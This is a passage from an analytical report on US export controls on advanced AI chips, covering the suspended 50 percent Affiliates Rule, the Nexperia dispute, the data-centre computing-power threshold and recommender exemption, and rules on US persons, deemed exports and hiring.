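- Kharon, writing shortly before BIS announced the rule, expected thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions.

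WireScreen's total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number of active buyers is smaller. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. The rule would still cover several times as many companies as the list names.

BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year. That estimate could be about right, since many of the subsidiaries the rule covers probably buy nothing subject to the EAR, and sellers who expect a refusal often don't apply. But the number of applications is a poor measure of the rule's cost, because it leaves out sales that companies abandon.

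Experts disagree about whether the extra coverage would achieve much. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that a 1 percent stake can give real control in China, so companies could quickly restructure to get below 50 percent. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected a substantial chilling effect on exporters. Both may be right, since listed companies with good advisers could restructure, while sellers might turn away harmless customers whose ownership they couldn't establish.

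Kharon describes a case that a 50 percent rule handles badly. In 2021 BIS listed two related companies, Info Rank Technology and Beijing E-Science, and a manager. It didn't list the companies' owner, who had run several other companies with that manager. The rule covers companies that a listed party owns but not a listed company's owners, so it wouldn't reach this owner or any company he owned outright.

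### The suspension

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had reached at the end of October. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but in early November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

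In a matching move, China extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organisations by two months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS has not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule in either of its decisions to suspend it. Whether the rule returns in January therefore seems to depend more on the trade talks than on how well a 50 percent test works.

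If the rule returns, it will cover every foreign company that Megaspeed half owns, including any that BIS didn't name in November. A supplier signing a contract for delivery in February has to decide whether to check for such ownership now, because the sale may be legal when it signs but prohibited when the servers arrive.

### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. It makes many of them on silicon wafers in Europe, then ships the wafers to a plant in Dongguan, China, to be cut and packaged. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia from the day the rule took effect.

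Three governments then acted within a week:

| Measure | Date in 2025 | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 29 September | Goods subject to the EAR going to Nexperia |
| Dutch government order | 30 September | Changes to Nexperia's assets, business or staff without the minister's consent |
| Chinese export ban | 4 October | Chips leaving Nexperia's plant and subcontractors in China |

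The Dutch minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, citing serious failings in how Nexperia was run and a risk that its technology and production would leave Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court granted a request from other Nexperia executives to suspend the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. China's commerce ministry banned the exports in response to the Dutch intervention.

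The Chinese ban was the only one of the three measures that stopped finished chips from reaching customers. Around 70 percent of Nexperia's European-made chips were packaged in China. Carmakers could find other suppliers, but they usually need months to test and approve a replacement part. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and other manufacturers warned of stoppages. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a payment dispute with the Chinese unit, which prolonged the disruption.

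The American rule had little direct effect on production. It didn't stop Nexperia from selling chips, and the temporary licence let suppliers keep shipping to its sites in the Netherlands and Germany, though not to its plants in China. But the rule probably contributed to the crisis. Court papers show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure, and he had his own reasons to intervene. The public record doesn't show how much the coming rule influenced him or the executives who went to court.

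China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The dispute inside the company continued, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended.

Nexperia clearly met the ownership test because its owner held every share. Carmakers were still caught by surprise, since few had any reason to study who owned a supplier of parts that cost a few cents each. BIS's estimate of 245 licence applications could not reflect the risk of a foreign government's retaliation.

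### Other ownership thresholds

Fifty percent is a common threshold, but other US laws use lower ones.

| Rule | Threshold | Whose stakes count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law (2024) | 20 percent | People and companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | The app may face a ban unless its owner sells it |
| Chip factory subsidy rules (2023) | 25 percent | The same four countries' governments, and people and companies based there | Subsidised chip makers can't share sensitive research or technology with the company |
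| Treasury sanctions | 50 percent | Sanctioned parties | Americans must freeze the company's property |
| Affiliates Rule (2025, suspended) | 50 percent | Listed parties | Sellers need a licence |
| China's rare earth export rule (October 2025, suspended that November) | 50 percent | Companies on China's own export control lists | China refuses licences in principle |

China announced its version ten days after the Affiliates Rule. The Chinese rule applied to exports of certain rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, and extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to subsidiaries in which they held half or more. A European joint venture owned half by an American company and half by a Chinese one could have fallen under both countries' rules if each parent was on the other country's list.

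The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the rules count different owners. The 20 and 25 percent tests count almost any investor from China, while the Affiliates Rule counts only parties on particular lists. If an ordinary Shanghai investment fund held 30 percent of a Singapore cloud company, the stake would exceed the thresholds in both the TikTok law and the subsidy rules. The Affiliates Rule wouldn't apply even if the fund owned the whole company, unless the fund or its owners were listed.

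A low threshold makes more sense when a government agency checks ownership than when sellers do. The Commerce Department can demand ownership records from the few dozen companies that apply for chip factory subsidies, but a distributor can't demand them from thousands of customers. At 20 percent, it would also have to trace many more small shareholdings. BIS asked in 2025 whether its own threshold should be lower than 50 percent. A lower threshold would make restructuring more expensive for listed companies, which would have to give up more of each subsidiary, but it would also cover more joint ventures in which the listed party has little influence.

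## Coverage by use and by amount of computing power

The headquarters test treats a Chinese insurer that wants one server the same as a Chinese laboratory that wants ten thousand. Tests based on use and quantity can distinguish between them. SIA (2025), the American chip makers' trade body, had earlier objected that the AI Diffusion Rule applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" and covered consumer products as well as data-centre ones.

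The remote access rule adds tests of both use and amount of computing power in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. BIS calls it an end-use control, but the amount of computing power matters much more than the use. Apart from an exemption for recommender systems, it doesn't matter what the customer does with the chips, so the rule treats a Chinese drug company that simulates molecules the same way as a developer of language models.

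### Which sales section 744.24 covers

The section applies to the AI chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090, and to related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies to products that contain such chips but appear elsewhere on the control list as encryption equipment. It does not apply to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, although 3A090 covers that memory.

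A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the sale. Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 H100s to a Finnish data centre with only Nordic customers. If the data centre signs up a large Chinese customer a year later, the distributor has done nothing wrong. But if the Finnish company was telling its lenders about a Chinese anchor tenant before the sale, and the distributor had seen the documents, the distributor would struggle to deny knowledge.

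The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Like the headquarters test, the section doesn't cover sales within the United States, so a data centre in Virginia can buy chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. This leaves a large gap in the written rule, but BIS may find it easier to tolerate because American authorities can demand the Virginia company's records.

The rule covers customers if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, though the meaning of "headquarters" and "ultimate parent" is uncertain. BIS includes both direct and indirect access, and computing power provided "to or for" such a company. The rule therefore still covers an Oslo data centre if a Singaporean reseller rents its chips and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou. The word "for" probably also covers a Norwegian contractor that trains a model on the Hangzhou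 company's behalf.

### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,831. AMD lists a top speed of 1,307.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for its MI325X.

```
Nvidia H200:    989.43 × 16 = 15,831 TPP
                12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 = about 758 chips

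AMD MI325X:   1,307.4  × 16 = 20,918 TPP
                12,000,000 ÷ 20,918 = about 574 chips
```

These figures are consistent with the January 2026 licensing policy, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives both chips as examples of products with a TPP below 21,000. With a TPP below that limit, a data centre would need at least 572 of either chip to pass the threshold, compared with about 300 of the newer Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta. The fifth of the 72-chip racks used there would take a data centre past the threshold.

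TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do in total, so a customer willing to wait longer can still train a substantial model below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same speed on 16-bit numbers. On 758 H800s, which would stay below the threshold, the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

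The threshold is a much bigger obstacle to training the largest models. A customer with 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical of large training runs, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Researchers estimate that some models released in 2025 took more operations than that to train. BIS aimed the rule at computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold does little to stop a Chinese company from running a finished model for paying users, since the company can spread those users over many data centres.

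### One customer or all of them together

The rule's published explanation doesn't settle whether each Chinese customer gets its own 12,000,000 TPP or all of a data centre's Chinese customers share one allowance. BIS refers to data centres that supply significant computing power to "companies" from the restricted countries in the summary, but to "an entity" in the background section. Summaries by Wiley's lawyers and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) also use the singular.

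Shared counting seems the better reading. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a single data centre or a linked group, which makes the data centre the unit of measurement. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the restricted countries separate, and recommends that industry send BIS comments on how computing power is added up.

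On this reading, a small customer can need a licence because of a large one. Take the Chinese clothing chain whose Milan branch wanted a server with eight H100s to forecast demand, and suppose it decides to rent one instead:

| Customer of the data centre | Servers | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Internet group with headquarters in Shenzhen | 94 | 11.90 million |
| Clothing chain's Milan branch | 1 | 0.13 million |
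| Total for covered companies | 95 | 12.03 million |

The two customers exceed the threshold only when combined, so the data centre needs a licence to take on the branch. If the branch had arrived first, the Shenzhen group could have rented only 93 servers without a licence. The data centre would have a commercial reason to keep its allowance for the bigger customer.

Separate counting would better fit the aim of limiting model training, because a hundred unrelated companies with a few servers each can't combine them into one training run without cooperating. But it would also make evasion easier, because a laboratory could rent through several companies with no visible connection, and a data centre could serve ten of them with almost 120 million TPP in total.

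It is also unclear how to count shared hardware. If 20 Chinese customers take turns on the same 700 H100s, they never use more than about 11 million TPP at once. Adding up the most that each customer may use would give a far higher total. The lower figure makes more sense for a threshold based on speed, but an operator that relies on it takes a risk until BIS confirms that method of counting.

### Linked data centres

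BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between two buildings and running them as one system.

In 2022, BIS addressed the same problem with a physical measure, defining a supercomputer as a system with a stated amount of computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a small warehouse. The space was easy to measure, but a company could easily avoid the definition by splitting the computing power between two buildings. Network links are a better guide to what the chips can do together, since training one model across several sites requires fast connections between them.

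Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centres to protect customers from local failures. A provider with sites in Dublin, Frankfurt and Madrid might therefore have one allowance for all three, even if each of its Chinese customers uses a single site. Three independent companies in the same cities would have one allowance each. A Chinese laboratory could rent 94 servers from each company, as long as nobody linked them. It could use the servers to train three smaller models, though training one large model would be inconvenient.

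### When the use or the customer changes

Chips can come under the section years after their sale. If a data centre bought them for a permitted use and later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS requires the owner, operator or other party making the change to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. For example, a bank that takes over a bankrupt data centre in Helsinki would need a licence before using it to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, even though the chips would not move.

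The same provision creates a risk for data centres with mixed-nationality customers. For example, a start-up whose managers and parent company are in London might rent 800 H100s in Helsinki. These chips total about 12.7 million TPP, none of which counts. If a Shenzhen group then buys the start-up, all of it counts, even though the same engineers are running the same programs. The data centre may not learn of the purchase until afterwards.

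A change in management could have the same effect without a sale. If the start-up's founders gradually began to run it from Shenzhen, it would be hard to say when the data centre first needed a licence. A rental contract can require customers to report a new owner, but founders who work in two cities may not know when their headquarters has moved.

### The deadline and the chances of a licence

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. The agencies may take 90 days or more to decide, so an operator that applied on 1 December could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Chips already on their way to a buyer get a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

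BIS warns of "future export restrictions" for operators that miss the deadline. This suggests that BIS may enforce the deadline by cutting off their supply of new chips, as well as through ordinary penalties. The threat would worry a cloud company that needs to replace its hardware every few years, but would matter less to the owner of a single data centre who already has enough chips.

BIS reviews the applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling the most powerful chips to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China. For example, ByteDance would probably be refused if it tried to buy 1,000 H100s for use in Norway, but a Norwegian data centre that applied to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance would have some chance of approval. One reasonable argument for the difference is that the Norwegian company keeps the hardware and can cut off access. BIS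 does not yet have a record of decisions that operators could use to estimate their chances.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

An operator that applies for a licence must describe its activities to date, and BIS and outside lawyers disagree about whether some of them were legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster doubts the rule's statements about past deployments and advises companies to assess their enforcement risk. If a past sale of chips was illegal, the supplier and anyone who knowingly deals in those chips could face penalties.

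The lawyers can cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which put remote computing outside the EAR. The rentals were also publicly known. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Chinese AI companies as renting Nvidia chips legally overseas while a US agency studied how they did it.

BIS's position can also be defended. BIS describes the existing headquarters test as covering chips exported "for" Chinese-headquartered entities. Read broadly, that could include chips that a data centre owns but orders especially for one Chinese tenant. The old opinions dealt with the cloud provider's service and did not decide whether someone could sell hardware to a provider for such a tenant. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that selling chips to a cloud provider could need a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies to use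 in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The lawyers seem to have the stronger position on ordinary commercial rentals. A warning that covers only weapons and military intelligence implies that other uses were allowed. BIS itself also calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", and an extension would hardly be necessary if those controls already covered every rental. BIS's argument is more plausible where a supplier, a data centre and a Chinese tenant planned the purchase together. Even then, a company that relied on 17 years of published opinions would have a good defence against any claim that it knew it was breaking the law.

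### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-centre licence does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". BIS says online retailers and social media companies, for example, use these systems, and that their functions do not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced models. In its explanation, BIS identifies the systems by what they do for a business rather than by their size or design. EconoTimes refers to "qualifying" systems, so a customer can't count on the exemption merely because it is an online retailer.

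The exemption keeps the rules from covering many uses they shouldn't. A short-video app or online marketplace has to choose what to show each user within a fraction of a second, and an app with hundreds of millions of users needs a great many chips to do it. Without the exemption, a Chinese marketplace's European data centre could need a licence to run product recommendations. BIS considered only what else the computing power could be used for. Many supporters of the TikTok law that Congress passed in 2024 were worried about the recommendations themselves, which they thought Beijing could use to influence Americans.

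The exemption is also limited. ByteDance still needs a licence to buy the chips itself, and the five-country requirement means that a Brazilian company buying them for TikTok's use in Pecém needs one too.

Verifying how chips are used is difficult because the same chips can recommend videos and train language models. A data centre operator that rents out bare servers usually can't see what programs its customers run, but it can measure electricity use and network traffic. Demand for recommendations rises and falls with users' waking hours, while training a large model tends to keep all the chips busy day and night for weeks as they exchange data in a regular rhythm.

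But companies also have to train their recommender systems, and the traffic from that can look much like traffic from other training. Recommender designs have become more like those of language models too. In 2024, engineers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) that treats a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. A customer could also run recommendations in the daytime and use the idle chips for something else at night.

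A data centre would get better evidence by running the recommender software itself, or by reserving certain servers for that software and limiting the network connections between them. Contracts could give the data centre the right to inspect logs. The distributor that sold the chips has little evidence beyond the data centre's assurances.

It also matters whether exempt computing power counts towards the threshold. Suppose a Chinese app company uses 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 100 for a chatbot in the same building. If only the chatbot's chips count, the total is about 1.6 million TPP and the data centre needs no licence. If all the chips count, the total is about 33 million. BIS's statement that the requirement will not apply to recommender systems supports the lower figure, but the need for a licence would then depend on how the customer labels those 2,000 chips.

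### Defining an AI company by what it does

The Treasury's rules on American investment abroad come much closer to defining a Chinese AI company. Since January 2025 they have required Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and have prohibited others. A company is normally a "covered foreign person" if it has both a stated connection to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and a stated technological activity. The connection can be incorporation, headquarters, principal place of business or at least 50 percent Chinese ownership. For AI, the activity is developing a system of one of these kinds:

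| AI system | American investment in the developer |
|---|---|
| Intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| Trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Intended for cybersecurity or the control of robots | Reported |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Reported |

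If a system falls into both groups, the prohibition applies.

A financial test also covers some companies further up the ownership chain. It applies to a company that holds a stake, a board seat or contractual control in a Chinese AI developer if such developers account for more than half of the company's revenue, profit, capital spending or operating expenses. Suppose a Cayman parent owns a games studio in Tokyo and a young AI laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory brings in only 10 percent of the group's revenue but accounts for 70 percent of its capital spending. The test covers the parent because exceeding half on any one of the four measures is enough. A test of revenue alone would miss many AI start-ups because they spend heavily long before they sell much.

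The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would give this system a new legal basis, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. Americans would have to report certain transactions with foreign persons engaged in "notifiable technologies" and could not carry out certain transactions with those engaged in "prohibited technologies". The Treasury would keep definitions from its current rules where the new law allows. It is taking comments until 7 December 2026.

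A definition like this in a chip rule would exempt many harmless buyers from the headquarters test. The clothing chain in Milan could buy its server as long as it didn't develop one of the listed systems. At 40 percent of its top speed, a server with eight H100s takes about a year to perform 10²³ operations, far more than a sales forecast needs. A supermarket's Japanese subsidiary would no longer be covered just because the supermarket has its headquarters in Shanghai.

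But chip sellers would have trouble applying it. An investor can ask to see a start-up's accounts and technical plans before investing, and can decline if the founders refuse. Many of a server distributor's customers would refuse to reveal how they train their models. The distributor may also handle more orders in a week than the roughly 100 notifications the Treasury Department received in the programme's first 21 months.

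The definition would also miss companies that haven't trained a model yet. A laboratory founded last month has no model above 10²³ operations, but it needs chips to train one. To include such companies, BIS would have to cover planned training as well as past training, and a buyer can lie about its plans.

Another drawback of counting operations is that a customer can split its training between data centres in Oslo and Madrid, and neither data centre's records would show the total. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is a cruder measure of what a company is doing with AI, but a data centre can check it from its own records just by counting the chips it rents out.

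## Coverage of people: the nationality of engineers

The EAR apply to individuals as well as to companies and shipments. BIS restricts what US citizens and residents may do for certain foreign chip makers, even when the goods involved contain nothing American. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A firm with an American engineer in Shanghai and a Chinese engineer in California may have to comply with both rules. Neither rule stops most engineers from using their employer's AI chips.

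### Limits on US persons

The October 2022 rule required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip plants in China. Controls on goods alone would have left a gap, because an American engineer could have helped such a plant install Japanese machines. BIS counts the following as US persons for this purpose:

- US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum, wherever they work
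- companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches
- anyone who is in the United States

The last group includes foreign nationals while they are in the United States. A Dutch engineer working in the Connecticut office of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, is a US person while there, but a Dutch colleague at its headquarters in the Netherlands is not.

A US person needed a licence to approve a shipment to an advanced plant, to deliver one, or to service the plant's equipment. Clerical staff who arranged transport or prepared invoices didn't need one, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation. BIS counted each building as a separate plant, so a US person needed a licence to maintain machines in an advanced building but not in a neighbouring one that made older chips. The licence requirement applied even to someone who didn't know whether a plant was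 advanced enough to be covered.

These limits apply to making chips, not to training AI models, so this provision does not require INF Tech's founder, reportedly a US citizen, to get a licence to run an AI company in Shanghai. Other provisions do restrict Americans' support for weapons programmes and military intelligence.

### The resignations of October 2022

The limits took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rule. Fortune (2022) reported that ASML told its American staff that day to stop all dealings with Chinese customers. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, told employees with US nationality to stop research immediately.

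The three big American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, stopped services to the affected plants. The electronics trade site Evertiq reported that they had also withdrawn their American workers from China. According to IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*, American staff reportedly resigned one after another at four Chinese organisations: the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, a Shanghai chip research centre and Hangzhou HFC Semiconductor.

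Many senior people in China's chip industry had built careers in the United States and become US citizens before returning. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* describes several such executives at the targeted firms. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S* names Yin Zhiyao, the chairman of the equipment maker AMEC, and counts at least four US citizens among the executives of Piotech, another equipment maker. The Wall Street Journal found more than 40 Americans in key executive posts across the industry, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022).

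Those 40 were people whose jobs were at risk, not people who had left, and no reliable public total of departures exists. The effect of losing staff is also hard to separate from the effects of the rest of the rule. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* (2022) reports that shares in SMIC, China's largest foundry, fell 9.3 percent in three days. But BIS had restricted equipment sales at the same time.

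ASML's first response went further than the law required. Its internal letter, quoted in NextShark's *Biden’s new export curbs place many Chinese Americans at risk*, barred American staff from serving "any customers in China" while the company worked out which plants the rule covered. Customers making older chips also lost support. BIS did not publish its guidance on clerical staff and separate buildings until 28 October, more than two weeks after the limits took effect.

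Executives at Chinese firms could resign, apply for a licence or give up their American status. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that green card holders faced the same choice. Yin seems to have given up his American citizenship to stay at AMEC, since the company's 2024 annual report lists him as a Chinese citizen. In his case, the rule did not remove his expertise from the Chinese chip industry.

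### The correction of October 2023

The 2022 limits also gave companies in allied countries a reason to avoid hiring Americans. If Dutch law allowed ASML to service a machine in China, a Dutch engineer could do the work, but an American from the same Dutch office needed a US licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected this in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule exempts US persons if their employer is headquartered in the United States or an allied country and no company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau owns a majority of it. Allied countries are those in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, two lists of friendly countries in the EAR. In 2023 these lists included Singapore, which BIS now lists among the five countries with an unacceptable risk of chip diversion.

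The table applies the correction to an American engineer at four employers.

| Employer | Headquarters | Ownership | Is the engineer spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Public shareholders | Yes |
| Nexperia | Netherlands | Wingtech, a Chinese group, owns all of it | No |
| A joint venture | Japan | A Chinese and a Japanese company own half each | Yes, since neither has a majority |
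| AMEC | China | Various investors | No |

The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, would cover the joint venture if its Chinese owner were on the Entity List, because the rule applies to ownership of 50 percent or more.

BIS said in its later FAQs that it wanted to prevent discrimination against American employees of foreign companies in allied countries, according to Duffy, Slack and Coval in *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. It therefore exempted only "natural" persons, meaning human beings. ASML's American subsidiary is a US person but not a natural person, so it still needs a licence for restricted work.

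The correction probably does little harm to security. The Dutch company could already send a Dutch engineer, so barring the American mostly changed who did the job. The correction does nothing for Americans at Chinese companies, and BIS widened the limits on them in the same month. Those limits now also cover support for advanced chip production at plants outside China, if the plant's owner or the owner's parent company has its headquarters in a restricted country. The limits are broader for chipmaking equipment. Duffy and colleagues explain that they apply whenever the equipment is going to a restricted country, whatever kind of plant will receive it.

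### Deemed exports and the AI chip rules

A "deemed export" covers technology or source code shared inside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in the next office, that can count as exporting the design to China under the EAR. A deemed reexport is the equivalent abroad, such as a Singaporean company showing the design to a Chinese employee in Singapore.

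The term "foreign person" excludes green card holders, refugees and people with asylum. BIS generally classifies foreign persons by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Singapore counts as Singaporean.

The main AI chip controls don't apply to deemed exports. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* sets licence requirements for AI chips and their related software and technology in paragraphs (a)(6)(i) to (iii), and paragraph (a)(6)(iv) provides that these requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". That was the text in June 2026. BIS rewrote part of paragraph (iii) in November but mentioned no change to the exclusion in its summary of the new rule.

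Even where the exclusion applies, other controls on the same technology can require a licence. BIS warned in 2022 that its anti-terrorism controls did so for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. The exclusion also doesn't cover sending the technology to another country. Nvidia doesn't need a licence under these paragraphs to show a chip design to a Chinese engineer in California, but it does need one to email the same file to Beijing.

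BIS has been stricter about some other technology. In September 2024 it added controls on quantum computing items and on gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest generation of chips. Companies generally need a licence to share this technology with nationals of China and other countries in groups D:1 and D:5. Staff already in their jobs on 6 September 2024 mostly kept their access, and a separate general licence covers some work on the transistors. A laboratory that hired a Chinese physicist in October 2024 therefore needed a licence to share controlled quantum technology with them, but would not have needed one if it had hired them in August.

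Whether BIS should treat AI chips in the same way is debatable. An engineer who learns how to design an AI chip can take that knowledge back to China, and BIS accepts that people retain what they have seen. But many of the engineers who design American chips are foreign nationals, and requiring a licence for each of them would slow the companies whose lead BIS wants to protect. BIS invited comments on deemed exports in October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exclusion was still in place nearly three years later.

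### Using an employer's chips from Singapore and Beijing

Suppose a Chinese citizen works as an engineer for a company that has H100s in a Singapore data centre. The engineer trains models on them, sometimes from the Singapore office and sometimes from Beijing. Several provisions together make it fairly clear how the rules apply, though no single provision deals with this case.

| Employer's headquarters | Using the chips from Singapore | Using the chips from Beijing |
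|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, if no controlled software or technology goes to Beijing |
| Singapore, with no Chinese parent | Yes, subject to any licence conditions | Probably, with the same limits |
| China | Only if the company has a licence for the chips or rents them within the data-centre limit | The same |

A deemed export involves technology or source code, and the controlled technology for AI chips is the knowledge needed to develop or produce them. Running a program on a chip therefore isn't a deemed export. An engineer in Singapore who trains a language model on an H100 doesn't learn how to make the chip. Even if the work did involve some of that technology, the exclusion for deemed reexports would normally apply.

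If an engineer travels to Beijing and uses chips in Singapore over a network, this isn't an export under BIS's cloud opinions as long as the engineer receives no controlled software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that the engineer must not receive a software licence key either. The employer therefore has to keep any controlled software on the server. The engineer also can't take the hardware along. Even a desktop computer with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, contains a controlled chip, so carrying it to Beijing is an export to China.

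The new data-centre licence doesn't change this for the first two employers. BIS bases it on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, so the engineer's citizenship and location don't make the employer Chinese. If a Canadian took over the job, every answer in the table would stay the same, even for the Chinese company.

The Singaporean employer has less certainty than the American one because its new chips now need a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to that licence. BIS has restricted remote users by nationality before, so the company would need to check its licence before letting anyone log in from China.

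Foreign companies usually employ people in China through a local subsidiary, which creates another problem. Under a literal reading of the rule, a subsidiary with its main office in Beijing could be "an entity headquartered in" China, even if its ultimate parent is in Singapore or the United States. Its use of the chips would then count towards the data centre's limit. The same would apply to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory if a local subsidiary employs the researchers. BIS probably doesn't intend this reading. One engineer is very unlikely to use the roughly 758 H100s needed to reach the limit, so the risk is mainly for companies with large teams in China.

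Until recently, the AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished models. It exempted sharing them with permanent employees of companies headquartered in the top tier of countries, which did not include Singapore. BIS never enforced this control, and Morrison Foerster confirm that the November rule removed it.

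### Export rules and hiring

American employers have also used export rules to turn away people whom the rules treat the same as citizens. In April 2023 the Justice Department announced a settlement with General Motors over its treatment of non-citizens. The company had required green card holders to show a foreign passport before starting work. The law firm Pillsbury points out that green card holders are already US persons under the export rules, so their other nationality was irrelevant. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 and train its staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023).

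In August 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to hire them because of their status. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department replied that refugees and people granted asylum can work with controlled material without further government approval, just as citizens can. No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. A federal judge in Texas halted the case on constitutional grounds in November 2023, and the department moved to drop it in 2025.

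Neither case concerned AI chips, and two prominent cases can't show how common the practice is. The law firm Clifford Chance also paid $132,000 in 2018, and Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019, to settle claims that they had excluded non-citizens after misreading export rules. In Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Hiring Case Shows Export Control, Immigration Law Clash* (2023), lawyers said SpaceX's alleged mistake was not unusual.

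JD Vance, then a senator, criticised the department's cases in a letter reported by Export Compliance Daily (2023). Employers have some reason to complain, because sharing technology with the wrong person can be a crime and checking people's status in the wrong way can be discrimination. But the mistakes in these cases were avoidable, because the definition of a US person is short and public. The National Law Review reports that the department's guidance advises employers to reduce the risk by keeping export checks separate from Form I-9, the paperwork that proves a new employee may work in the United States.

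Chinese engineers on temporary work visas have less protection against hiring discrimination. Immigration law generally doesn't stop an employer from preferring citizens to visa holders, though other laws forbid rejecting someone for being of Chinese origin. An employer can therefore reject a visa holder to avoid dealing with deemed export licences, even for a job that normally doesn't require one, such as training models on H100s.

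## Customer checks, and why suppliers refuse more business than the law requires

A supplier's sales or compliance staff have to apply BIS's definitions, often within days and with whatever documents the customer sends. If the documents leave any doubt, the supplier can investigate further, apply for a licence or turn the customer away. For a small order, refusing is often the cheapest option.

### What the law treats as knowledge

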